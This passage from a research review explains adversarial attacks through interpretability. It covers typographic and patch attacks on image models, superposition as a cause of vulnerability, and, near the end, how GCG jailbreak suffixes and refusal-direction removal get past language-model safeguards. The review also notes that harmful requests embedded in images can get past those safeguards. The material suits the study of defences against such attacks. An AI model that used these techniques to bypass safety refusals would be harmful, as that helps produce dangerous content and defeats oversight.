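Only some of these attacks were predicted from the network's internals. The researchers found "iPod", "pizza" and "shark" by trying short class names until some worked, and they don't trace the iPod label to a particular neuron. "Trash" is better evidence, because they chose it after seeing that a neuron for waste containers also responded to that word. Even there, they changed the picture rather than the neuron, and the word must affect other neurons too.

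Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, intervened on the network itself. They used newer versions of CLIP, which cut a picture into patches and use components called attention heads to gather information from the patches into a summary. Probes on the summary showed that information about the object builds up gradually across layers, while information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a probe could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

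The researchers ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to patches containing text. They went down the list, blocking each head's contribution to the summary and keeping it blocked if this raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point. They blocked at most 10.1% of the heads, which raised accuracy on a set of attacked ImageNet pictures by up to 22 points. In a separate test, they left the heads unblocked but diverted the heads' attention away from the picture. The more attention they diverted, the less the written word affected the label.

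The written word is meaningful in all three senses because it predicts the label in captioned pictures, people can recognise it, and researchers can partly separate its effect from the object's.

### Handwritten notes and newer models

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated word sits next to an object. They made a control version of each photograph by covering the writing with the note's own colour. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers also tested chatbots that accept pictures:

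| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models process images with the CLIP model in the first row. On its own, that CLIP model chose the written word about two-thirds of the time, but the largest LLaVA model usually named the object. So CLIP's output must still contain a good deal of information about the object, and a large language model can often distinguish the object from the writing. Training data also matters, since one CLIP design scored from 68.4% to 91.8% on the photographs with visible writing, depending on which of ten datasets it was trained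 on.

Work from 2026 suggests the weakness persists. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that suppressing the text-reading parts of the image encoder made several recent vision-language models better at answering questions about pictures with misleading writing. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to write misleading text that suits the scene and choose where to put it. SceneTAP fooled leading models even with physical text in real rooms. In a different attack, the picture contains a harmful request instead of a false label. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that this attack still sometimes gets past the safeguards of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hardly ever when the letters are very small, as one would expect if the attack works only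 when the model can read the text.

### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Attacks that use nameable objects also work on networks not trained on captions. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found such attacks on GoogLeNet, the network that labelled the panda a gibbon. They recorded the activations at one random place in each of a million photographs and mapped them so that similar activations were close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce that average. They also estimated which classes each cell's activations supported.

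To find an attack, they compared the cells that support two similar classes. One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it classified the image as "baseball". They also got the network to classify a frying pan as a wok by adding noodles.

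Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten such patches on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The label changed to the intended one in about 2 of 5 photographs, or 1 of 2 when they chose the best corner and size. They acknowledge that stickers optimised by computer work much more reliably, that comparing many pairs of classes reveals no such attack, and that they tested only one network. But a person using only the map could choose an ordinary object and make the network fail in a predicted way, which is good evidence that the map shows something the network uses.

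### Searching for objects that fool a network

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, started with computer-optimised attacks. They adjusted the internal activations of an image generator rather than pixels, so the patches contained shapes and objects instead of noise. Each patch covered a sixteenth of the picture. Patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers guessed that a traffic light might work too. In their example, pasting one into the picture changed the classifier's answer from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97%.

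The researchers wanted to know whether the patches worked because of the visible circles or because of what they call "hidden motifs". A photograph of a real traffic light is a good test, because no one has optimised it to contain a hidden pattern. But they tried up to ten natural objects for most of their attacks and illustrate each attack with the 6 photographs out of 50 where it worked best, so the examples show that nameable objects can fool the network but not how often they do.

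Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search:

1. Generate patches that make photographs of one class look like another class to the network.
2. Record how the network's second-to-last layer responds to these patches and to 265,457 natural images.
3. Take the 300 natural images with the most similar responses, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class.
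4. Paste each one into 50 photographs and keep the ten that work best.

They ran this on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. The success rate is the share of photographs that get the target label with the patch, minus the share that get it without. Of the 50,000 natural images they kept, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%, as did 10.4% of patches cut from real photographs of the target class. Many of the successful attacks are easy to describe. Adding a cat makes the network classify an envelope as a carton, and adding a black and white bird makes it output "killer whale".

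The natural images did much worse when the classes were unrelated. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. The generated patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only 1 of 1,000 natural images did. They acknowledge that their search may have missed better images. But we would also expect this result if the generated patches get much of their strength from details that no one would mention when describing them.

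None of these experiments quite measures how often a description is enough to recreate an attack. The 6.9% figure comes from images that the computer chose by their activations, not by a description. The 2 in 5 from Carter and colleagues comes closest, but the same people interpreted the map and chose the objects. A direct test would give someone only the sentence "cats make envelopes look like cartons", let them pick new photographs of cats, and count how many worked. Some attacks would probably fail this test. When the network misclassified one breed of dog as another, the successful patches shared brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and grass, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these mattered. Interpretability tools have also found comparatively few bugs that no one knew about before, as Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature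 Synthesis Tools*.

### Visible and imperceptible attacks on the same model

All of these attacks are plainly visible. A printed word changes about 8% of the pixels, many of them by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows. The attacks show that a concept can mislead a network, but not that imperceptible perturbations also work through concepts.

Fort (2021), in *Pixels still beat text*, tested CLIP on small CIFAR-10 photographs using both written words and pixel perturbations. When he pasted handwritten class names onto the photographs, CLIP usually answered with the written word. When the word was the correct one, accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Even with a word pasted on, a barely visible perturbation could switch CLIP's answer to a third class that matched neither the photograph nor the word.

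In one example, CLIP classified a bird with a "deer" sticker as a deer, and a perturbation then made CLIP classify it as an automobile with 98% confidence. When Fort confined the perturbation to the area outside the sticker, confidence was still 96%. When he confined it to the sticker, it often failed to change the label. He suggests this may be because the sticker is small. The perturbation evidently doesn't need to alter the writing to override its effect. It might still activate the same "automobile" neurons that the written word would, but we can't tell from Fort's experiments because he looked only at CLIP's answers.

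### Whether having a name makes a difference

One could argue that it doesn't matter whether people can name what misled the network. Whether a network relies on noodles to recognise a wok or on a texture no one can describe, it has learned a pattern that usually predicts the label, and the attacker supplies that pattern in an image without the object.

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues support this reply because they don't specify which changes an attacker may make. The usual limits on these changes rule out sticking a legible note on an apple. If notes are allowed, the word on the note is a useful non-robust feature, just as an unnameable texture can be.

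The reply doesn't fit the baseball, though. Photographs of sharks rarely contain baseballs, so the network can't have learned that one predicts the other. Carter and colleagues blame a detector that responds to both stitching and teeth. Casper and colleagues draw the same distinction among their own attacks, attributing the cats and envelopes to biases in the dataset and the black and white birds to the way the network represents pictures. An unnameable texture could mislead a network in either way too, so being able to name what an attacker added doesn't show whether the fault lies in the data or in the network.

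## How overlapping concepts can produce attacks that look like noise

Detectors that respond to two unrelated things, like the one for stitching and teeth, may be common. If a network has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, its representations of unrelated concepts will overlap almost everywhere, though usually only slightly. Instead of adding a baseball, an attacker could then make a few hundred changes too faint to notice, such as adding a trace of stitching or brick or removing a little moss, each of which moves the network slightly towards "shark". A person could name each change, but together they would look like noise that no word describes.

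This is the interference account. It resembles the earlier example of 1,600 weak numbers that mattered only in total, but each of those numbers slightly predicted the label. Brick and moss may have nothing to do with sharks in the data, and matter only because of where this network happens to store them.

### How small overlaps add up

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold a vast number that are nearly perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible word pieces from 4,096 numbers. Overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs, because features that seldom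 occur together seldom interfere.

If an activation $h$ is a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each of length one and multiplied by its strength $a_i$, the network can read feature $j$ by taking the product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term, $a_j$, is the feature's own strength, and everything after it is interference from the other features. The overlap $v_j^\top v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same.

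Suppose an attacker can change the strength of any feature by at most 0.05, where 1 means the feature is fully present. Raising the target feature by 0.05 raises its readout by 0.05. Suppose also that 400 other features each overlap with the target by 0.05, some positively and some negatively, so that their directions are about 3 degrees from perpendicular to the target's. Changing one of them by 0.05 shifts the target's readout by only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But if the attacker raises all those with positive overlap and lowers all those with negative overlap, the 400 changes add 1.0. This is enough to make the target register as fully present, although no feature has changed by more than 0.05.

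Ordinary pictures don't have this effect. If ten of the 400 features are present at full strength, their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.16. A network can learn to remove interference of this size by subtracting a small constant, as Gorton and Lewis explain, but subtracting that constant does little against interference of 1.0.

When the 400 directions are also perpendicular to one another, the 400 changes together move the activation exactly one unit along the target's direction. Later layers then receive the same change that a real instance of the target would cause, and a probe on this activation would also detect the target.

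In the example, the attacker can adjust features directly. A real attacker can change only pixels, and each pixel affects many features. Researchers have therefore started with toy networks whose inputs are the features themselves.

### Changing the overlap in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. The networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they packed in more features per dimension, reaching more than three times the vulnerability of a network without superposition. The researchers hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability this explains.

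Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Their network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $x'$ is the rebuilt list, $b$ holds the constants that suppress small interference, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They controlled superposition through the data, because a network packs in more features when each one is rarely present. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked each with changes limited to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features had settled into opposite pairs.

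They then intervened in the other direction by training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Of the two networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Many of the robust networks withstood attacks better than their features per dimension would suggest, so which features overlap probably matters too. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition by adversarial training, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

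In 2023 Casper, who had worked on the copy/paste attacks, objected that the original toy experiment measures features per dimension by adding up the squared weights, so doubling every weight would quadruple the measure without necessarily changing what a network does. A reader replied that this network uses the same weights to compress and to rebuild, so rescaling them would spoil the output. Casper's other, stronger criticism is that a network that has learned more features gives an attacker more features to exploit, which might explain the added vulnerability even if overlap played no part. Changing the sparsity of the data doesn't show which explanation is right.

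### Estimating overlap in a real network

No one can count the true features of a real network, so superposition can't be measured directly as the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four ResNet18 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with increasing budgets. They limited each SAE to 8, 16 or 32 active entries and measured its error in reconstructing the activations. The error was smaller for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations are harder for an SAE to reconstruct when more features share the same space, and they could not think of another change to the network that would lower the error.

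A drop in SAE error could also come from a change in the number of features present in each picture. Suppose a layer has 100 features on 100 perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition, and a typical picture contains 30 of them. An SAE limited to 8 entries will rebuild that layer poorly. If adversarial training cut the 30 to 10, the error would fall sharply without any change in overlap. SAE error is therefore only a proxy for superposition, and the experiment doesn't show whether reducing superposition in a real network would make it more robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to test this.

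They also counted how many SAE entries were active on 100,000 clean images and on attacked versions:

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The rise from 126 to 351 is what we would expect if PGD works by nudging many overlapping features, and a defender might hope to use it as an alarm. But an SAE trained on ordinary activations may also need many entries to rebuild any activation unlike those it was trained on, whatever made it unusual. The one-step attack left the count in the last stage almost unchanged. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps can better exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer. (There is also a slip somewhere in the description of the network, since the layer widths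 they give, up to 2,048, are too large for a ResNet18.)

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They also used SAEs, but measured how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the entries:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activation. Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one entry has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

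When a network had two classes to tell apart, adversarial training raised $F$ to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, $F$ often fell, by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. But a rise in $F$ need not mean more interference, because a layer with spare neurons can add features without making any of them overlap. The two studies may not disagree about ResNet18, because Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect such a hard task to push a network towards fewer features.

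### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the best attack in advance. Each input lists some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total, so a computer can check after every attack whether the correct label has changed. The network compresses the input $x$ into $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and gives each class $c$ the score $w_c^\top h$. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ must overlap.

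To turn class $s$ into class $t$, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, so the difference grows by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e \delta$. For a change of fixed length, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The trained networks encode a class's evidence in $h$ along nearly the same direction they use to read it out. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $w_i^\top(w_t - w_s)$, which depends only on how the classes overlap.

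Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the same attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 for every 1 it moves from class 1 to class 2. The biggest change is then to a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target, so someone who saw only the perturbation would have trouble guessing its purpose.

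Attacks found by PGD closely matched the formula. The cosine between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match confirms the derivation but provides little evidence about whether overlap causes the vulnerability, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is the formula itself. An independent replication in 2026 found that PGD matched the formula even when every class had its own perpendicular direction and the attacks failed. Square Attack is a better test because it searches without gradients, so its attacks would not match the formula automatically. With 90 classes, their cosine with the formula was 0.55.

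The evidence that overlap matters comes from removing it. When $m$ equalled $k$, Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts and found no attack that changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. They also measured accuracy under attack as they added classes, and the replication repeated this:

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
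|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The 92.0% can be consistent with no successful attacks, because the remaining 8% may include inputs that the network misclassified even without an attack and inputs whose correct label the attack changed. The replicators trained their networks four times as long and attacked with the random restarts that the paper describes but the released code omits, so their numbers differ, but the trend is the same.

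These figures are also a partial answer to Casper's point about the number of features. A network with five classes in five dimensions was right 92.0% of the time under attack, while one with six classes in two dimensions was right 31.0% of the time. One additional class can hardly explain so large a difference. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

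### When attacks transfer between toy networks

An attack designed around one network's overlaps should fool a second network only if the two networks' features overlap in the same places. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with 45 pairs of separately trained networks, each with seven classes in two dimensions. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence tended to appear in pairs of classes, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours often active together, there was only one good arrangement, apart from rotations, which leave the angles between directions unchanged. In that case, 98% of attacks transferred.

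The replication found the same order but different percentages, and it cast doubt on part of the explanation. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that features that often occur together move towards perpendicular directions, which avoids interference. The replicators saw this in networks with spare capacity, but in networks with less capacity the paired features moved closer until they shared a direction.

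Transfer therefore doesn't help us choose between this account and the one from Ilyas and colleagues. In both, networks trained on similar data end up with similar weaknesses, though in this account that happens because the data determine which features are close together.

### Image classifiers with and without a bottleneck

To find out whether any of this carries over to photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack they made two lists. One recorded how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score up or down, and the other recorded how far each class direction overlapped with $w_t - w_s$. They left out the original and the new class, which would agree automatically, and correlated the rest. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with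 a budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With a two-dimensional bottleneck, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation of 0.89 is partly built in, because all ten scores depend on two numbers and can't move independently. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the correlation, since a ResNet-50 with the same bottleneck classified 94.5% of unaltered images correctly and still had a correlation of 0.80.

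Only the bottom row resembles an ordinary classifier, which usually has more dimensions than it needs for ten classes. In that row, the overlaps between classes account for about 3% of the variation in how an attack moves the other scores, yet the attack succeeds about as often as before. Giving each class its own dimension raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered images rose by more than 30. If crowding in the last layer were the main cause of vulnerability, accuracy under attack should have risen much more.

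Stevinson and colleagues read the flat right-hand column differently. They compare it with accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures, which rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, and conclude that vulnerability to attack is not just a result of a network being too small. That seems right, but it doesn't make the column any easier to explain by overlap between classes. Interference could still occur in earlier layers, where thousands of unnamed features may overlap. To measure it there, researchers would first have to identify those features, and Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary SAE results.

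A network can also crowd its classes together without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a routine training setting that keeps weights small, causes a network to use fewer of its dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in a vision transformer with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard training practice may create vulnerabilities. But they report only the correlation for these networks, not how often attacks succeeded. The correlation was also as low as in the ten-dimension network when weight decay was 0.1, the setting they used in their other experiments.

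### A 3 and a 0 that make a 5

An attack through interference can be easy to see. Wilkinson and Anley drew one by hand in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. They trained a network on handwritten digits and compressed its features, nearly 40 of them in active use, into two dimensions. The network was only slightly less accurate as a result (94.34%, compared with 95.81% without compression). On a plot of the feature directions, those for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0.

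They therefore drew a black and white figure that combined parts of a 3 and a 0. Only features for 3 and 0 were active before the squeeze. After it, the network recovered the features for 5 and classified the drawing as a 5, whereas the unsqueezed branch of the same network favoured 3. A person can name the parts of this drawing, explain the mistake, and make another such drawing without using gradients. Training had taught the network to handle combinations that occur in real digits, but gave it no reason to handle a mixture of 3 and 0.

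Fitting 40 features into two dimensions is extreme crowding, so Wilkinson and Anley also looked at a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, a language model from Google. On average, a feature's largest overlap with another feature was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. Four features that each overlap with a target by 0.25 could in principle produce a full-strength false reading together. They acknowledge that some of these overlaps probably reflect related meanings, as between "dog" and "puppy", rather than crowding. They don't know how an attacker would get the right features into the same place in a language model at the same time, and they don't claim to explain ordinary adversarial perturbations.

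### The objection from deep, narrow networks

Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They expect an attack to exploit whatever weakness needs the smallest change, which may be interference between features in a network with little room to store them and something else in a network with plenty. A classifier that adds up the 1,600 weak numbers, for example, is vulnerable without superposition, since it has only one feature to store.

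Casper doubted that superposition matters much even in real networks that have it. A narrow layer has to hold more information per neuron than a wide one. He argued that if this crowding causes vulnerability, deep and narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of weights, and he cited research that found the opposite. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 networks. For a fixed amount of computation, robustness improved as they made networks deeper and narrower, until the ratio of their depth measure to their width measure reached about 7 to 3.

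A commenter on Casper's argument saw no reason for the narrow networks to have more superposition if they learn the same features and have as many neurons in total. Casper answered that superposition depends on how many features each layer has to represent. This seems the better view, because features in the same layer interfere with each other. However, a deep network may not need to represent every feature in every layer.

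The evidence for the objection is also less direct than it needs to be. Huang and colleagues trained all their networks adversarially, so they measured which shapes benefit most from that training, not which are most vulnerable without it. They matched the networks on amount of computation, not on accuracy or number of weights. Past the 7 to 3 ratio, robustness fell rapidly, as one might expect if very narrow layers become too crowded.

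Evidence from other work on architecture is mixed. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing the width or depth of a network's later layers improves robustness, up to a limit. The width result is some evidence against the interference account. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that greater depth makes networks more susceptible to attack, contrary to the finding Casper relied on. Changing depth or width alters so much else about a network that it is a poor test for superposition.

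### What a new network could learn from interference

Any account of attacks has to explain why a network trained on attacked, wrongly labelled pictures can correctly classify unaltered ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are themselves useful. This is their interpretation, and they did not repeat the training experiment.

The explanation works only if the combination includes something that real members of the class have. If an attack towards "ship" added only traces of brick and moss, a new network would learn to link brick and moss with ships, which wouldn't help it recognise real ships. In the example with 400 overlapping features, the attacker also raises the target feature by 0.05. A simple classifier trained on many such attacks would give the target feature no more weight than each of the other 400. If it then had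 to tell whether the target feature was at +1 or −1 in a real picture that also contained ten of the others, it would be right about 62% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

The overlap account would explain the relabelling experiment better if the overlaps reflected the data. Stevinson and colleagues found that separately trained image classifiers arrange their classes similarly, with cats close to dogs. If features overlap because they look alike or occur together in photographs, a trace of one is weak evidence for the other, and a new network can learn from it. But such a trace is then also a useful non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, so the experiment's result fits both accounts.

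The two accounts still differ on where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as non-robust without reference to any particular network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how much it overlaps with the directions that decide the label. Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis test this by tracking one feature of real photographs from a network with more overlap to one with less.

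Interference might also explain the adversarial bugs that Nakkiran built to fool one network and not its copies. When the data allow many arrangements of a network's features, each copy has its own accidental overlaps, and an attack on one rarely works on another, as in the toy networks where 5% transferred. Interference could also produce attacks that transfer, because the copies share their overlaps and weaknesses when the data allow only one arrangement.

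## Why unreadable suffixes can jailbreak language models

An adversarial suffix, such as the string of fragments in the earlier weapon example, is the closest language-model equivalent of the noise that makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Andy Zou and colleagues made the method widely known with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their search program, GCG, repeatedly swaps fragments of the string and keeps swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a reply that begins with "Sure" tends to go on to help with the request.

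A person can learn almost nothing about why the suffix works by reading it, but researchers have found that it changes something inside the model that people can name fairly clearly.

### The direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after each instruction ended. They averaged each group and subtracted:

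$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate direction for every layer and every position after the instruction. The researchers kept the candidate that worked best on a further set of instructions, meaning that removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and the model otherwise behaved much as before. To add the direction, they add $r$ to the activations of one layer. To remove it, they subtract from every activation $x$ whatever part of it lies along $r$:

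$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top x)$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 0). Adding it to a typical harmless activation gives (4, 1), which looks harmful to the later layers. Removing it from a harmful activation of (5, 2) leaves (0, 2).

Both changes worked in all 13 open chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing it raised the share of requests in a standard harmful set that Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B with the direction removed, the share was 22.6% when the conversation began with its developer's safety instructions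 and 79.9% without them. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed.

The direction's meaning is less clear. Arditi and colleagues chose it for its effect on refusals but computed it from harmful and harmless instructions, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing easy to name. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused. This is closer to refusal itself, but the refused prompts are probably also more harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), later researchers extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

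Models may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. But steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused, which the paper attributes to a core of features that all the kinds share. Treating refusal as a single direction is therefore a simplification, but a useful one for studying suffixes.

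Arditi and colleagues then tested one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random strings of the same length. The model's activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instructions had no suffix or a random one. The adversarial suffix made the activations look much like those for harmless instructions. So an unreadable suffix can work by changing something inside the model that people can measure and at least roughly name.

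### Attention in the last tokens before the answer

The same experiment suggested how the suffix does this. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to it instead.

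Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, followed this up on a much larger scale. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each against a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the end of a user's message and the start of the reply to mark the change of speaker. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix, and the attacks consistently failed. To check whether the suffix works only by making the reply open with "Sure", they repeated the test with an agreeing opening already written into the reply. For most suffixes, blocking the same attention still made more than 60% of the attacks fail.

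Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failure and one success on the same request, and copied the attention output at the marker tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most cases, the model then complied. They attribute this to the suffix, but the copied output also includes any information that attention moved from the request to the marker tokens. The result is therefore better evidence of where the decision to comply forms than of which part of the prompt causes it.

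To measure each part's influence, they used the fact that an attention layer's output $Y$ is a sum of contributions $Y_i$ from the tokens before it. The share of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} Y_i,\; Y \right\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), and the suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%.

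In the upper half of the network, the suffixes' share at the last marker token was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind of text the researchers appended, including irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. The request's share fell sharply. Across 350 suffixes, those with a larger share at one middle layer also tended to work on more requests (rank correlation 0.55). The pattern held among failed attacks alone, so a large share isn't just a by-product of success.

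If this is how suffixes work, weakening the strongest attention contributions should protect the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues took all contributions from the user's text to the marker tokens, picked the 1% with the highest attention scores, and shrank them to a tenth of their size. This requires no knowledge of whether a prompt contains a suffix. They tested it on 1,500 prompts per model:

| Model | Attack success before | After | General knowledge score before | After |
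|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The drop is good evidence that the attacks depend on this route, but weaker evidence that the method would work as a defence. The suffixes came from a search against unprotected models, and an attacker who knew about the change could search for suffixes that work despite it. All three models are also small. The hand-written jailbreak had a much lower share than the suffixes, so readable jailbreaks may well work differently.

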